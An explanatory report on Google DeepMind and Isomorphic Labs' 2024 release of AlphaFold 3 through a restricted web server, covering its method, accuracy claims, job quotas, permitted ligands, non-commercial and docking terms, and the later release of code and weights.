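# The May 2024 launch of AlphaFold 3 as a server-only model

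## AlphaFold 3 and what was released on 8 May 2024

AlphaFold 3 is a machine-learning model that predicts how proteins, DNA, RNA and small molecules fit together in three dimensions. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announced it on 8 May 2024, published a paper about it in *Nature*, and opened a free website where scientists could request predictions. They did not release the code or trained weights, so for the next six months academic researchers could use the model only through the website.

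Google DeepMind is a London-based AI research laboratory owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet spun Isomorphic Labs, a for-profit drug-discovery company, out of DeepMind in November 2021 to build on AlphaFold, with Demis Hassabis running both, as Kahn reported in *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* (2021).

### Proteins, ligands and complexes

A protein is a long chain of amino acids, small chemical units that come in twenty standard kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, speeds up only certain reactions because only certain molecules fit the hollow in its surface. DNA and RNA, which store and carry genetic instructions, are chains of nucleotides. The order of the units in a chain is called its sequence. Structure prediction means computing the three-dimensional shape of a molecule,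 or of a group of molecules, from such sequences or from a chemical formula.

Proteins in a cell rarely act alone. Some bind to DNA to switch genes on and off, and antibodies bind to proteins on the surface of a virus. A small molecule that binds to a protein is called a ligand. Ligands include ATP, which cells use to carry energy, and many drugs. Molecules bound together in a definite arrangement form a complex. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), the Nature paper on the model, includes among its examples a complex of LGK974, a compound in clinical testing, and PORCN, an enzyme that attaches a fatty acid to certain signalling proteins. The model placed the compound within about one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of its true position on average, less than the length of a bond between two carbon atoms.

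That kind of picture helps a chemist see which atoms of a candidate drug and its target touch, and reason about what to alter so that the drug binds more tightly or avoids binding to some other protein. Google DeepMind wrote in its launch announcement, *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* (2024), that determining one protein structure by experiment takes about the length of a PhD and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A structure is still a long way from a medicine, though. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, whom GEN quoted in *AlphaFold 3 angst* (2024), pointed out that it does not show whether a molecule will pass toxicity tests or withstand metabolism in the liver.

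### From a list of molecules to a structure

AlphaFold 3 takes a list of molecules as input. For a protein, DNA or RNA chain, the input is the sequence and any chemical modifications. For a ligand, it can be a SMILES string, a standard text notation for chemical structures. The model outputs coordinates for the atoms of the whole complex, along with scores that estimate how reliable each part of the prediction is.

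The model first breaks the input into tokens. Each token is a standard amino acid, a standard nucleotide, or a single atom of anything else. The model also draws on related sequences from other organisms, because two positions in a protein that tend to change together over evolution are often in contact. It then builds a table of its current estimates of how each pair of tokens relates, and refines the table through 48 successive blocks of a network that Abramson and colleagues named the pairformer.

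A diffusion module, which uses the same family of techniques as AI image generators, then turns the table into a structure. During training, the team added random noise to the atom positions in known structures and had the network predict the true positions. To make a prediction, the model starts from a random cloud of atoms and removes noise step by step until a structure is left. Different random starts can give different structures, so the team usually made 25 predictions for each target and kept the one with the highest confidence score.

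AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind unveiled in late 2020, predicted the structure of a single protein from its sequence. Other scientists soon found ways to use it for protein pairs, and DeepMind trained a version for that purpose, AlphaFold-Multimer. Neither could predict structures containing ligands, ions, DNA or RNA, partly because AlphaFold 2's last stage assembled structures from geometric pieces particular to amino acids, which drug molecules lack. AlphaFold 3's diffusion module moves individual atoms instead, so one network can handle nearly every type of molecule in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimentally solved structures.

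The change introduced a problem, because diffusion models can produce plausible-looking structure in floppy regions of a protein that have none. To reduce this, Abramson and colleagues trained AlphaFold 3 partly on AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions, which show floppy regions as long loose loops. They reported that this greatly reduced the problem, but still listed it among the model's limitations. They also noted that the model predicts a single static pose, although real molecules move.

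### The accuracy claim

At launch, Google DeepMind claimed "at least a 50% improvement" over existing methods for predicting how proteins interact with other types of molecule, and double the accuracy in some important categories. These figures came from the developers' own tests.

Abramson and colleagues tested ligand predictions on PoseBusters, a benchmark of 428 experimental protein–ligand structures made public in 2021 or later. They trained a separate copy of the model for this test, using only structures from before October 2019, so that its training data did not include the test structures. A prediction counted as correct if it placed the ligand within two ångströms of the true position on average. *Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs reveal AI able to predict large swathes of molecular biology* (Kahn, 2024) reported the scores on launch day as 76% for AlphaFold 3 and 52% for the best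 earlier software.

The announcement called AlphaFold 3 "50% more accurate" on this benchmark. The success rate rose by about 46% in relative terms, while the failure rate halved, from 48% to 24%. The announcement's wording fits the increase in the success rate better, if 46% is rounded up to 50%.

The comparison favoured conventional docking software in one respect. These tools compute how a small molecule fits into a protein whose structure is already given, and in this test they started from the solved structure of the same complex they were predicting. Nobody has that structure in advance in real work. AlphaFold 3 had only the sequence and the ligand's formula, and still clearly outperformed them. However, Abramson and colleagues did not remove test proteins that resembled proteins in the training data, so the 76% is an average over familiar and unfamiliar targets. They also published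 a breakdown by similarity.

Kahn reported that AlphaFold 3 could predict 65% of DNA interactions, compared with 28% for the next best system. For complexes of proteins with DNA or RNA, the paper uses a score based on how closely the predicted distances between atoms across the contact match the experimental ones. The two numbers are therefore probably average scores rather than shares of interactions predicted correctly, though the gap is large either way.

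On ten RNA structures from a public prediction contest, AlphaFold 3 did worse than an entry that human experts had helped to prepare. It predicted complexes of antibodies with their targets much more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, but the best results came from running the model with as many as 1,000 random starts per target and keeping the prediction with the highest confidence score.

### Four things a developer can release

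The dispute after the launch was about what the companies had shared. The developer of a model like AlphaFold 3 can release a paper, access to predictions, the code, or the weights, and each lets outsiders do something different.

Nature published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024, free to read. Its long supplement included pseudocode, which describes the algorithms step by step but cannot be run by a computer. The experimental structures and sequence databases used in training were already public. The supplement also contained AlphaFold 3's predictions for the PoseBusters benchmark, so anyone could rescore them and check the reported ligand accuracy. But a sceptic could not test the model on a new protein–drug pair of their choosing.

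In a server-only release, users send inputs to the developer's computers and get predicted structures back, but the developer withholds the code and weights. AlphaFold Server opened on 8 May 2024 and was free for non-commercial research. It offered what the companies described as the majority of the model's capabilities, with a daily limit and a fixed list of permitted ligands. Lindsay Willmore, a research engineer at DeepMind, said that someone who cannot program can paste in the sequences and the name of the small molecule, press a button and wait a few minutes (Google, 2024). By mid-July users had generated more than a million structures.

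For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind had also published a free database of about 200 million predicted protein structures. No such database could cover AlphaFold 3, because there are far too many possible combinations of molecules to compute in advance. Users therefore had to request predictions one at a time, and they could do so only through the companies' own server.

Code is the program that runs or trains the model. DeepMind had made AlphaFold 2's code open source. GEN reported that other groups had built on it by setting up their own servers and developing methods for particular types of protein.

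Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. The code predicts nothing useful without them, so an outsider who has only the code must repeat the training. Having the weights as well lets outsiders run the model on their own machines, as often as the hardware allows, and study how it behaves. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that many people had spent time after AlphaFold 2 working out where the system succeeded and failed. He said this would be impossible for AlphaFold 3 until DeepMind released the weights or someone else reproduced the results.

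On 8 May the companies released neither code nor weights. The code-availability statement in the paper by Abramson and colleagues refers readers to the server and the pseudocode and ends with "Code is not provided." It does not mention weights. Isomorphic was already using the full model for its own drug programmes and with pharmaceutical partners.

### From the launch to the November release

The companies' position changed within a week. On 13 May Tom Goddard, a developer of the molecular viewer ChimeraX, told users on the program's mailing list that a contact at Google DeepMind had said there were no plans to release the code or let other programs submit requests to the server. Another list member replied with a link to a post on X by Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's vice-president of research and a co-author of the paper. Goddard (2024) then copied the post to the list with its time stamp,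 11:27 a.m. on 13 May 2024. In it, Kohli announced a doubling of the server's daily limit and wrote that the team was working on releasing the model "(incl weights) for academic use" within six months.

The release came on 11 November, two days before that period ended. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, told the same list that the code was available for non-commercial use, and that anyone who wanted the weights had to fill in a form and wait two or three days for approval. *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (The Decoder, 2024) quoted terms that limited the weights to non-commercial organisations, such as universities and research institutes, and people working on their behalf. DeepMind published inference code, the part that runs a trained model, according to *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024), which Nature attached to the paper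 on 27 November.

The main dates, all in 2024, are these:

- 8 May: Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs announce AlphaFold 3. Nature publishes the paper, and AlphaFold Server opens with a limit of ten jobs a day, a job being one prediction request.
- 13 May: Kohli raises the limit to 20 jobs a day and promises an academic release, with weights, within six months.
- 22 May: Nature responds to its critics in an editorial, *AlphaFold3 — why did Nature publish it without its code?* (2024).
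- 11 November: Google DeepMind releases the code, and makes the weights available to academic researchers on application.

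## What users could run: daily job limits and permitted molecules

AlphaFold Server limited the size of each job and the number of jobs a user could run per day, and it accepted small molecules only from a fixed list. The job limits were workable for most biologists but too restrictive for most researchers who study prediction methods. The fixed list prevented academics from running the model on new drugs.

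### One job, from login to result

Kinases are enzymes that move a phosphate group from ATP onto another molecule, usually with the help of magnesium ions, and many cancer drugs work by blocking one. For example, a biologist might want to see how ATP and one magnesium ion fit into a protein kinase 300 amino acids long.

The biologist needs only a web browser and a Google account. *A step-by-step guide to generating predictions with AlphaFold Server*, part of an online course from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), describes the process. The course dates from after the November release, so some details may differ from launch day. The biologist pastes in the protein's sequence as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, selects ATP and magnesium from a menu, and sets the number of copies of each. To attach a phosphate group to the kinase itself, the biologist clicks on the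 amino acid to be modified and chooses from another menu.

A preview page then shows how many jobs the user has left that day, and confirming the job uses one. A job of about 1,000 tokens usually takes three to six minutes, and one of 3,600 tokens takes six to eight, though jobs can take longer when the server is busy. Fewer than one job in a thousand fails. A job can fail, for example, because it contains a sequence that closely matches one from a restricted list of viruses.

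Each job returns five structures, and the results page shows the highest-ranked one. All five come from a single seed, the number that sets the model's random choices. In their tests, Abramson and colleagues used five seeds to generate 25 predictions per target. Repeating that procedure on the server would take five jobs for one complex, half the daily allowance at launch.

The scores that come with each structure estimate how far to trust it:

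- pLDDT rates the model's confidence in the position of each atom, from 0 to 100. The results page colours the structure by this score.
- PAE estimates, for every pair of tokens, how far out of place one would be if the prediction were lined up on the other. It is useful for judging whether two parts sit correctly relative to each other.
- pTM rates the complex as a whole, from 0 to 1.
- ipTM does the same for the contacts between its molecules.

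*Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) reports that pTM and ipTM values above 0.8 indicate a confident prediction and values below 0.6 a poor one. The server treats a ligand as a separate chain and also gives ipTM for each pair of chains, so the biologist can look up the score for the kinase-ATP pair.

To rank the five structures, the server combines several measures. The formula in EMBL-EBI's *Interpreting results from AlphaFold Server* is:

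ranking score = 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM + 0.5 × disorder − 100 × clash

Disorder is the fraction of the structure that looks floppy. Clash is 1 if many atoms overlap and 0 otherwise. In EMBL-EBI's worked file, ipTM and pTM are both 0.91, disorder is 0.18 and there is no clash, which gives 0.728 + 0.182 + 0.09 = 1.0. The disorder term rewards floppiness to counter the model's tendency to predict neat structure where a protein has none. The clash penalty is large enough to push any structure with badly overlapping atoms to the bottom of the ranking.

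The user can download a single zip file containing the five structures, their scores, a copy of the inputs and the terms of use for the predictions.

### The size limit

The server accepted up to 5,000 tokens per job. The kinase uses 300 tokens, one for each amino acid. ATP uses 31, one for each non-hydrogen atom (the model does not place hydrogens), and the magnesium ion uses one. The total is 332, or less than 7% of the limit. If one of the kinase's amino acids carried a phosphate group, the server would count that amino acid atom by atom, adding about nine tokens.

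EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server* attributes the 5,000-token limit to the computing power that large structures require. The model's table of token pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens. The table has about 110,000 entries for the kinase job and 25 million for a job at the limit.

The limit probably applied from the first day. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, reports working under it during CASP16, a prediction contest that ran over the summer of 2024. It is also close to the 5,120-token cap that Abramson and colleagues had used for their main test set before the server opened. The model itself could handle larger structures, since the examples in the Nature paper include a 7,663-residue part of a human ribosome, the machine that builds proteins.

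Few single proteins come near 5,000 amino acids, but large assemblies do. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Structural bioinformatic study of human mitochondrial respiratory integral membrane megacomplex*, had planned to model three of the complexes that cells use to produce energy. The server could not process structures that large, so they modelled only the twenty membrane proteins of one complex, which fitted within the limit. They wrote that the server occasionally failed to produce a prediction even for structures below the limit.

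Users who study membrane proteins could also use up tokens quickly. The server does not represent cell membranes, but EMBL-EBI mentions reports that adding 50 to 100 fatty acid molecules, such as oleic acid, imitates one. Oleic acid has 20 atoms other than hydrogen, so adding that many molecules takes 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Abriata and Dal Peraro show an example in which AlphaFold 3 arranged 50 lipid molecules into something like a membrane around two proteins.

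### The daily quota

The quota doubled from ten jobs a day to 20 within a week of the launch. It was still 20 in November, when The Decoder updated its article for the code release, and Chen and Zhang gave the same figure in February 2025. By July 2025 it had reached 30, according to *A structural and functional bioinformatics study of QTY-designed retinylidene proteins* (Pan, 2025). The second increase therefore came when academics could already apply for the weights and run the model themselves.

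For the kinase, ten jobs a day is plenty. The quota becomes a problem when the question involves many combinations. Suppose a laboratory has 100 proteins and wants to know which of them bind to each other. Each protein can pair with 99 others, and counting each pair once gives 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs. At one job per pair, a single user would need:

| Jobs a day | When | Time for 4,950 jobs |
|---|---|---|
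| 10 | 8 to 13 May 2024 | 495 days |
| 20 | from 13 May 2024 until at least November | 248 days |
| 30 | by July 2025 | 165 days |

These figures assume one seed per pair. Running five seeds per pair, as in the paper's tests, would take almost seven years at ten jobs a day.

None of the ways to speed this up was very good. Ten colleagues with an account each could finish the single-seed version in about 50 days at the launch quota, but they would have to enter the jobs by hand because Google DeepMind did not let other programs submit them. A user could also put several proteins into one job. Sixteen proteins of 300 amino acids each come to 4,800 tokens and contain 120 different pairs. But the server would try to model all sixteen together instead of testing each pair alone, and proteins that compete for the same surface can mask each other's contacts.

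The quota also made the paper's antibody results impractical for a single user to reproduce. Running 1,000 seeds for each of the 71 test complexes, at one seed per job, would take 71,000 jobs, or more than 19 years at ten jobs a day. Accuracy on antibodies kept improving as the number of seeds rose, so a user who ran only a few would generally get worse results than the published ones. In the paper's tests, extra seeds did not improve accuracy as much for other types of molecule.

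### The permitted molecules

For proteins, DNA and RNA, the server offered everything the model could do. Users could enter any sequence of standard units, as long as it had at least four units and the whole job stayed under the size limit. For everything else, users had to choose from lists.

On 13 May 2024 Goddard told ChimeraX users that Google allowed no small-molecule ligands "except for some very common ones like ATP". Elofsson, who used the server that summer, likewise found only a few standard ligands. EMBL-EBI's later description covers these groups:

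| Type of input | What users could choose |
|---|---|
| Ligands | Common biological molecules, from ATP to chlorophyll, including fatty acids |
| Ions | Common metal ions and chloride |
| Changes to proteins | Common modifications, from phosphorylation to citrullination, and chains of most common sugars |
| Changes to DNA and RNA | Common modifications, such as methylation and formylation |

*How to use AlphaFold3 to predict protein structures*, an undated guide from the commercial supplier EnkiLife, lists ten ions that users could include: magnesium, zinc, chloride, calcium, sodium, manganese, potassium, iron, copper and cobalt.

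The biologist in the example could therefore model the kinase with ATP and magnesium, but a chemist who had just made a new inhibitor for the same kinase could not include the inhibitor in a job. Many kinase inhibitors bind in the pocket where ATP normally binds, so the chemist could use the server to see ATP in that pocket but not the inhibitor. The terms of use also forbade using docking software to fit the inhibitor into the predicted protein structure.

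The restriction also kept outsiders from checking the paper's 76% success rate on drug-like molecules of their own choosing. They could not repeat the paper's example of LGK974 bound to its target. Testing the permitted ligands would have revealed little about the model's accuracy on new compounds, because molecules such as ATP appear in many of the experimental structures used to train it.

The list also left out some common biological molecules, such as retinal, a form of vitamin A that was still missing in 2025. Pan studied opsins, the light-sensitive proteins in the eye and in some microbes, which work by holding retinal. Pan predicted the protein structures without retinal, arguing that the proteins fold before it enters. To study one of them with retinal in place, Pan had to insert the molecule by hand and simulate the movement of the atoms with other software.

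The model itself has none of these limits. AlphaFold 3 accepts practically any small molecule as a SMILES string, and so does the code that Google DeepMind released in November. Mintlify's *Specifying Ligands and Modifications*, a third-party copy of the code's documentation, also describes a way for users to define a molecule in full themselves. Google DeepMind acknowledges in *AlphaFold 3*, the notes published with the code, that the server offers "a more limited set of ligands and covalent modifications".

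The companies chose to restrict the list of permitted molecules. Kohli linked the access restrictions to Isomorphic's drug business in remarks that The Decoder (2024) quoted the day after launch. The server's inability to predict water molecules or hydrogen atoms is separate from these restrictions.

### Biologists and methods researchers

Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist at the Fox Chase Cancer Center who reviewed the paper for Nature, told GEN that the server suited cell biologists interested in a particular pair of proteins, who could enter a few jobs by hand. He said it failed scientists who develop prediction methods because they need to run calculations in bulk.

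Pan's study supports the first half of this. It compared twelve natural opsins with twelve versions redesigned to dissolve in water, then modelled both versions of three of the microbial proteins in groups of two or three copies. These 30 predictions would take one day at the 2025 quota and three days at the launch quota. Pan was listed as an independent researcher, as was Edward Chen, the first author of the mitochondrial study. Both had free use of a model that otherwise needs a powerful graphics processor, a local copy of large sequence databases and someone who can install the software. Google DeepMind advertises this benefit on its product page, *AlphaFold Server*, which offers predictions to anyone "regardless of access to resources".

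Usage was heavy from the start. On 16 July 2024, Google reported a million structures, or about 14,500 a day since launch. The number of users is hard to estimate from this figure. If Google counted one structure per job, the daily average would equal the full quota of 20 jobs each for about 725 people. If it counted all five structures that a job returns, the average would equal the full quota for about 145 people. Most users presumably ran far fewer jobs than the quota allowed, so the real number of users was probably much higher in either case.

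The server's input restrictions, as well as its quota, limited methods researchers. Experts can often improve a prediction by carefully choosing the related sequences that the model draws on, but EMBL-EBI notes that the server did not let users supply these sequences or their own templates, the known structures that the model can use as a guide. Abriata and Dal Peraro list well-chosen sequences among the techniques that helped the leading groups in CASP16 beat AlphaFold's default predictions for protein complexes.

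Server users also cannot inspect or change the model's inner workings. Mohammed AlQuraishi gave GEN an example of the research this rules out. His group had built OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 that outsiders can retrain. They found that after training only on alpha helices, in which the protein chain coils, it could still predict the rough shape of beta sheets, in which stretches of protein lie side by side. An experiment like that shows whether a model has learned something general about proteins or has mostly memorised shapes. It requires retraining the model on chosen data, which users cannot do through a server.

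Both groups described their own needs accurately, and those needs do not conflict. A free website serves biologists who want a few predictions well, but offering one did not require keeping the code private. Since November 2024, both the website and the code have been available.

### The server in the CASP16 contest

The best record of serious work under these limits comes from CASP16, the 2024 round of the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Groups predict structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published, so nobody can tune a method to the answers. Arne Elofsson, a bioinformatician at Stockholm University, entered AlphaFold 3 using only the public server because the model was not yet available to install locally.

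Elofsson made two entries. For the first, he ran the server with default settings and submitted its five structures with as little intervention as possible, though this still took a good deal of manual work. For the second, he ran more seeds and picked structures by score and by eye.

Some targets exceeded 5,000 tokens. Elofsson chose where to cut these into overlapping pieces, predicted each piece separately and joined them by lining up the parts they shared. For complexes of several RNA chains, the server often placed the chains on top of each other. This happened in 309 of the 420 structures it produced for these targets, and Elofsson resubmitted the jobs until he had five usable structures for each target. At five structures per job, 420 structures amount to 84 jobs, or more than four days of one user's quota.

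In an early phase of the contest, entrants also did not know how many copies of each molecule a complex contained. For complexes made of one repeated protein, Elofsson typically tried every number from one to six and compared the confidence scores. Trying every combination for complexes of different proteins would have taken too many runs, so he started with one copy of each and added more until the confidence fell. The automatic entry's first choice was right for 14 of 41 targets.

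The server did not offer the exact drug-like ligands, so Elofsson ran the predictions with the most similar permitted ligand, chosen mainly by its number of carbon atoms. He then built a three-dimensional model of the real ligand with another tool and superimposed it on the substitute. This could not test AlphaFold 3's ability to place the real ligand, because the model never received it. Elofsson also submitted these entries in the wrong file format, so the organisers did not score them.

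For proteins, RNA and DNA, the server made an independent test possible within months of the launch. The test's organisers used it as a baseline, and every team that worked by hand could consult it. Elofsson found the server close to the best entries in most categories. His extra runs and manual selection did not significantly improve on the automatic entry, so for most of these targets a tight quota would have made an ordinary user's predictions only slightly less accurate.

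One comparison supports the case for running models in bulk. On protein complexes, the server scored an average of 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.46 for a standard run of AlphaFold 2. But MassiveFold, which runs AlphaFold 2 many more times for each target, did about as well as the server. Groups could do this with AlphaFold 2 because they had its code and weights. Elofsson could not say whether running AlphaFold 3 more times would have raised its scores in the contest, although his group has since found that it does for antibodies.

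Abriata and Dal Peraro report that in later baseline runs on the contest's drug-like ligands, AlphaFold 3 placed the molecules better than many entrants and some specialised docking tools. The server could not accept those molecules, so the runs presumably used the code that Google DeepMind released in November.

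## The non-commercial terms and the limits on using predictions

AlphaFold Server was free, but users had to accept terms that limited who could use it, for what purpose, and what they could do with its predictions. The limits on predictions were the broadest, since they barred even academics with no commercial aims from putting a structure from the server into docking software or using it to train a similar model.

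### Who could use the server, and for what

Google set these rules in two documents. The AlphaFold Server Terms of Service cover use of the website. The Output Terms of Use cover the predictions and still apply when a user passes a prediction on to someone else.

The AlphaFold 3 website has been limited to non-commercial research since launch week. *AlphaFold 3 is out but*, a post on the chemistry blog MacinChem, noted the restriction on 10 May 2024. EMBL-EBI's list of permitted users includes individuals, universities, non-profit organisations, research institutes, and educational and government bodies, but not companies.

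The terms restrict what the server may be used for as well as who may use it. A university biologist, for example, may use it for university research but not for paid consulting for a drug company.

When Google DeepMind released the weights to academics in November 2024, it attached similar terms. The form on which researchers request the weights summarises them, in some places more explicitly than EMBL-EBI's description of the server's terms. This table compares the two summaries:

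| | Server (EMBL-EBI) | Downloadable weights (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Individuals and non-commercial organisations | Non-commercial organisations, including journalism bodies, and people working on their behalf |
| Purpose | Non-commercial use only | No commercial activities, including research on behalf of companies |
| Docking with predictions | Forbidden | Not mentioned |
| Training similar models on predictions | Forbidden | Forbidden |
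| Publishing, sharing and adapting predictions | Allowed, with notice of the terms | Allowed, with notice of the terms |

An independent researcher such as Pan could use the server, but Google DeepMind requires anyone requesting the model weights to name, on the application form, the non-commercial organisation they belong to.

### The docking ban

Docking software tries a small molecule in many positions within a chosen region of a protein's structure and gives each position a score that estimates how tightly the molecule would bind. Chemists often run thousands of compounds through the software and test only the best-scoring ones in the laboratory.

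The server's output terms forbid putting a predicted structure into any "automated system" for working out how the protein binds ligands or peptides (short chains of amino acids). The terms name two widely used docking programs, Glide and AutoDock, as examples. The ban was on the server's website by 14 October 2024.

Together with the fixed list of permitted ligands, the ban on docking left little room to study new compounds, even in research unrelated to drugs. The large milkweed bug, for example, eats poisonous plants and stores the poisons for defence. In *Substrate Specificity of ABCB Transporters Predicted by Docking Simulations*, Röpcke, Lu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Hamburg studied how well two of the bug's transport proteins bind these poisons. Most of the poisons in the host plants are not commercially available, so docking was an attractive way to start. But the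 server did not offer the poisons the team wanted to study, and its website warned against using its structures with docking tools, so the team generated no AlphaFold structures.

They instead used SWISS-MODEL to build their models from experimentally solved structures of related proteins. Docking with these models suggested that one transporter binds two of the poisons, ouabain and digoxin, more tightly than the other does. Laboratory results were consistent with this. That transporter reached half its maximum activity at 7 micromolar ouabain, compared with 49 for the other, and at 9 micromolar digoxin, compared with 34.

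The ban did not stop this project, and it was not the team's only reason for avoiding AlphaFold. Röpcke and colleagues also cited warnings that docking works less well with AlphaFold 2's predictions than with experimental structures. The team was fortunate that solved structures of similar proteins existed. The ban would be a bigger obstacle for someone studying a protein with no close relative in the Protein Data Bank, because a predicted structure may be the only one available for docking.

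Some researchers docked molecules into AlphaFold Server predictions even though the terms forbid it. *Odorant-binding protein 84a-1 mediates detection of Guire No.82 mango volatiles*, a study of how a fruit fly smells mangoes, describes predicting the fly's proteins on the server and then docking mango scent compounds into them with AutoDock Vina. Docking happens on the user's own computer, so Google has no obvious way to detect it unless the user publishes the method. The ban probably had most effect on researchers who read the terms and chose to follow them.

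### The training ban

Users may not use AlphaFold's predictions to train similar machine-learning models for structure prediction. Without this rule, a rival could submit many sequences, collect the predicted structures and train a new model to reproduce them. This technique, called distillation, can transfer much of a model's ability without access to its weights. Google DeepMind itself trained AlphaFold 3 partly on predictions from AlphaFold-Multimer.

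Similar bans are common elsewhere in AI. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), a legal paper, most proprietary models come with terms that forbid using their outputs to train new models. Its examples include Anthropic's consumer terms and Google's Gemini terms. Meta included such a restriction with Llama 2 and lifted it for Llama 3.1.

AlphaFold Server's daily quota already made distillation slow, since one user running 20 jobs a day could collect predictions for at most 7,300 inputs in a year. The ban on distillation mattered more after November 2024, when academics with the weights could generate predictions in bulk.

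Under the ban, outsiders could still build a competitor by writing their own program from the published pseudocode and training it on the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. It is less clear whether they could use AlphaFold's predictions to train a model for a different task, such as estimating how well a protein dissolves. The phrase "similar to" suggests they could, but the ban also covers "related technology", a vague term.

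### Publishing and sharing

Users may publish, share and adapt their predictions, but they must give clear notice that further use is subject to the output terms and state any changes they made. A biologist can therefore put a predicted complex in a journal article, deposit the file in a public archive, or send it to a colleague at another university.

Because of the notice requirement, open and restricted data are often published side by side. For example, *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026), which studies whether the downloadable AlphaFold 3 model gives the same results on different types of computer chip, has one public archive for its inputs and another for its predictions. The inputs are under a licence that allows commercial reuse, and the predictions are under the AlphaFold 3 output terms. A notice in the paper also applies those terms to the tables and figures computed from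 the predictions.

The SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics runs CAMEO, a weekly public test of structure-prediction servers, under similarly split terms. CAMEO's data are generally free for any use, including commercial use, but its *Terms and Conditions* make AlphaFold 3's predicted structures subject to Google's output terms, so companies must treat those files differently from the rest.

### Hard cases for "non-commercial"

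The summaries state who may use the model, but they do not define commercial activity. The 10 December 2025 version of Google's later terms for AlphaGenome, a DNA-analysis model from Google DeepMind, uses much of the same wording and explains it in more detail. ScanCode LicenseDB's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use 2025* (2025) reproduces that version in full. Those terms do not govern AlphaFold, but they show how Google has interpreted similar language.

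If a drug company pays a university laboratory to study a protein that the company hopes to target, the laboratory may not use the weights, because their terms prohibit research on behalf of a company. The server's limit to non-commercial use suggests that the laboratory may not use the server either. A donation is harder to classify. If the company funds a doctoral student but the laboratory chooses the research question, it is unclear whether the student is working on the company's behalf. Under the AlphaGenome terms, a user may not give a company any rights in the outputs, except indirectly through a scientific publication, an open-source release or journalism. By that standard, a donation with no conditions would probably be acceptable, but a contract giving the sponsor rights to the predictions would not.

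An academic who founds a start-up can keep using the server for university research, but the start-up cannot use it because it is a company. The AlphaGenome terms exclude companies even when the work is non-commercial. The start-up also may not use the founder's old prediction files commercially, because the output terms still apply to them. But the founder may have learned from a prediction that a pocket in a protein was worth targeting, and then confirmed this by experiment. It is unclear from the summaries whether the start-up may build on the experimental result. Monash University, which provides AlphaFold 3 on its computing cluster, recommends legal advice for any project that has, or may have, commercial interests.

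A non-profit research institute that wants a patent is also a permitted user, but neither summary mentions patents, so it is unclear whether patenting counts as commercial. Patenting an invention to license it to a drug company for a fee looks commercial, while patenting it to keep it freely available does not. The patent's contents may also matter, because an application that reproduces a predicted structure uses the prediction directly, whereas one that covers a molecule the institute has since made and tested might not.

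EvolutionaryScale, which develops protein models, addresses these questions more directly in its *Terms of Use*. Its definition of non-commercial purposes excludes uses aimed at commercial advantage or at helping to develop a product for sale. The terms also specifically address patents connected with drug development and company-sponsored research. Google could have removed much of the uncertainty with a similar clause.

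The output terms forbid docking a compound into a structure from the server, even for academic research, so an academic who does this is in breach whatever "non-commercial" means. It is unclear which methods count as docking. Pan placed retinal in a predicted opsin by hand and then simulated how the atoms moved. Placing a molecule by hand is not an automated prediction, but simulating whether it stays in place comes closer to one. The clause also mentions only ligands and peptides, so it may not cover software that docks one full-sized protein against another.

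### Whether the docking ban covers the downloadable model

After the November release, academics could run AlphaFold 3 on their own machines, but it was unclear whether the docking ban applied to those predictions. In *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?*, posted on 30 December 2024 on GitHub, which hosts the code, SuhasSrinivasan (2024) quoted the server's clause about Glide and AutoDock. He or she asked the developers whether it also prevented users of the downloadable version from putting predicted structures into docking and simulation software.

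The question drew three comments, and GitHub listed it as open.

Google DeepMind's request form gives some reason to think the ban does not apply, because its list of key restrictions covers commercial activities and the training of similar models but omits docking. However, the form is only a summary and refers applicants to the full terms.

The answer matters less for a single compound than it did before November, because the downloadable model accepts almost any small molecule directly. It still matters for screening large collections, because docking is usually much faster than running AlphaFold 3 on each compound.

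The server's ban on using predictions for docking also matters for research on docking methods. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) presents a benchmark for these methods that includes protein structures predicted by AlphaFold 3. Anyone who downloads these structures must follow AlphaFold 3's terms of use. If the server's ban applied to them, researchers could not use them for docking, which is the benchmark's main purpose. The benchmark also provides structures predicted by another model, ESMFold, under a licence with no such restriction.

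By June 2026 Google DeepMind had relaxed the code's licence to Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use. It had not relaxed the separate terms for the weights, and the server was still for non-commercial use only. A company can therefore use the code freely but must train its own weights.

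## Pseudocode in place of code

Abramson and colleagues published a long technical supplement instead of code. It sets out AlphaFold 3's algorithms step by step. Outside teams used it to build working programs, the fastest in under four months, but it was of little help in checking DeepMind's own results.

### What the supplement contained

The supplement's pseudocode consists of 31 numbered algorithms. The rest of the supplement covers data preparation, the model's architecture, its confidence estimates, training, and evaluation. It also includes tables of input features and training settings.

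The paper is also quite specific about the training data and procedure. Abramson and colleagues list the public databases they used, with version numbers or download dates for most of them. Each training step used 256 examples. During the main stage of training, the team made 48 noisy copies of each example, which gave the model 12,288 copies to remove noise from per step. The team trained first on pieces of structures 384 tokens long, then on pieces of 640 and 768 tokens.

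A programmer still has to turn the pseudocode into code that a computer can run. A line of pseudocode might read "add random noise to every atom position" without specifying what numerical precision to store the positions in or how to fit the calculation into a chip's memory.

### From input to structure

*The Illustrated AlphaFold*, a visual guide for machine-learning readers, goes through the algorithms in roughly the order in which a program would run them.

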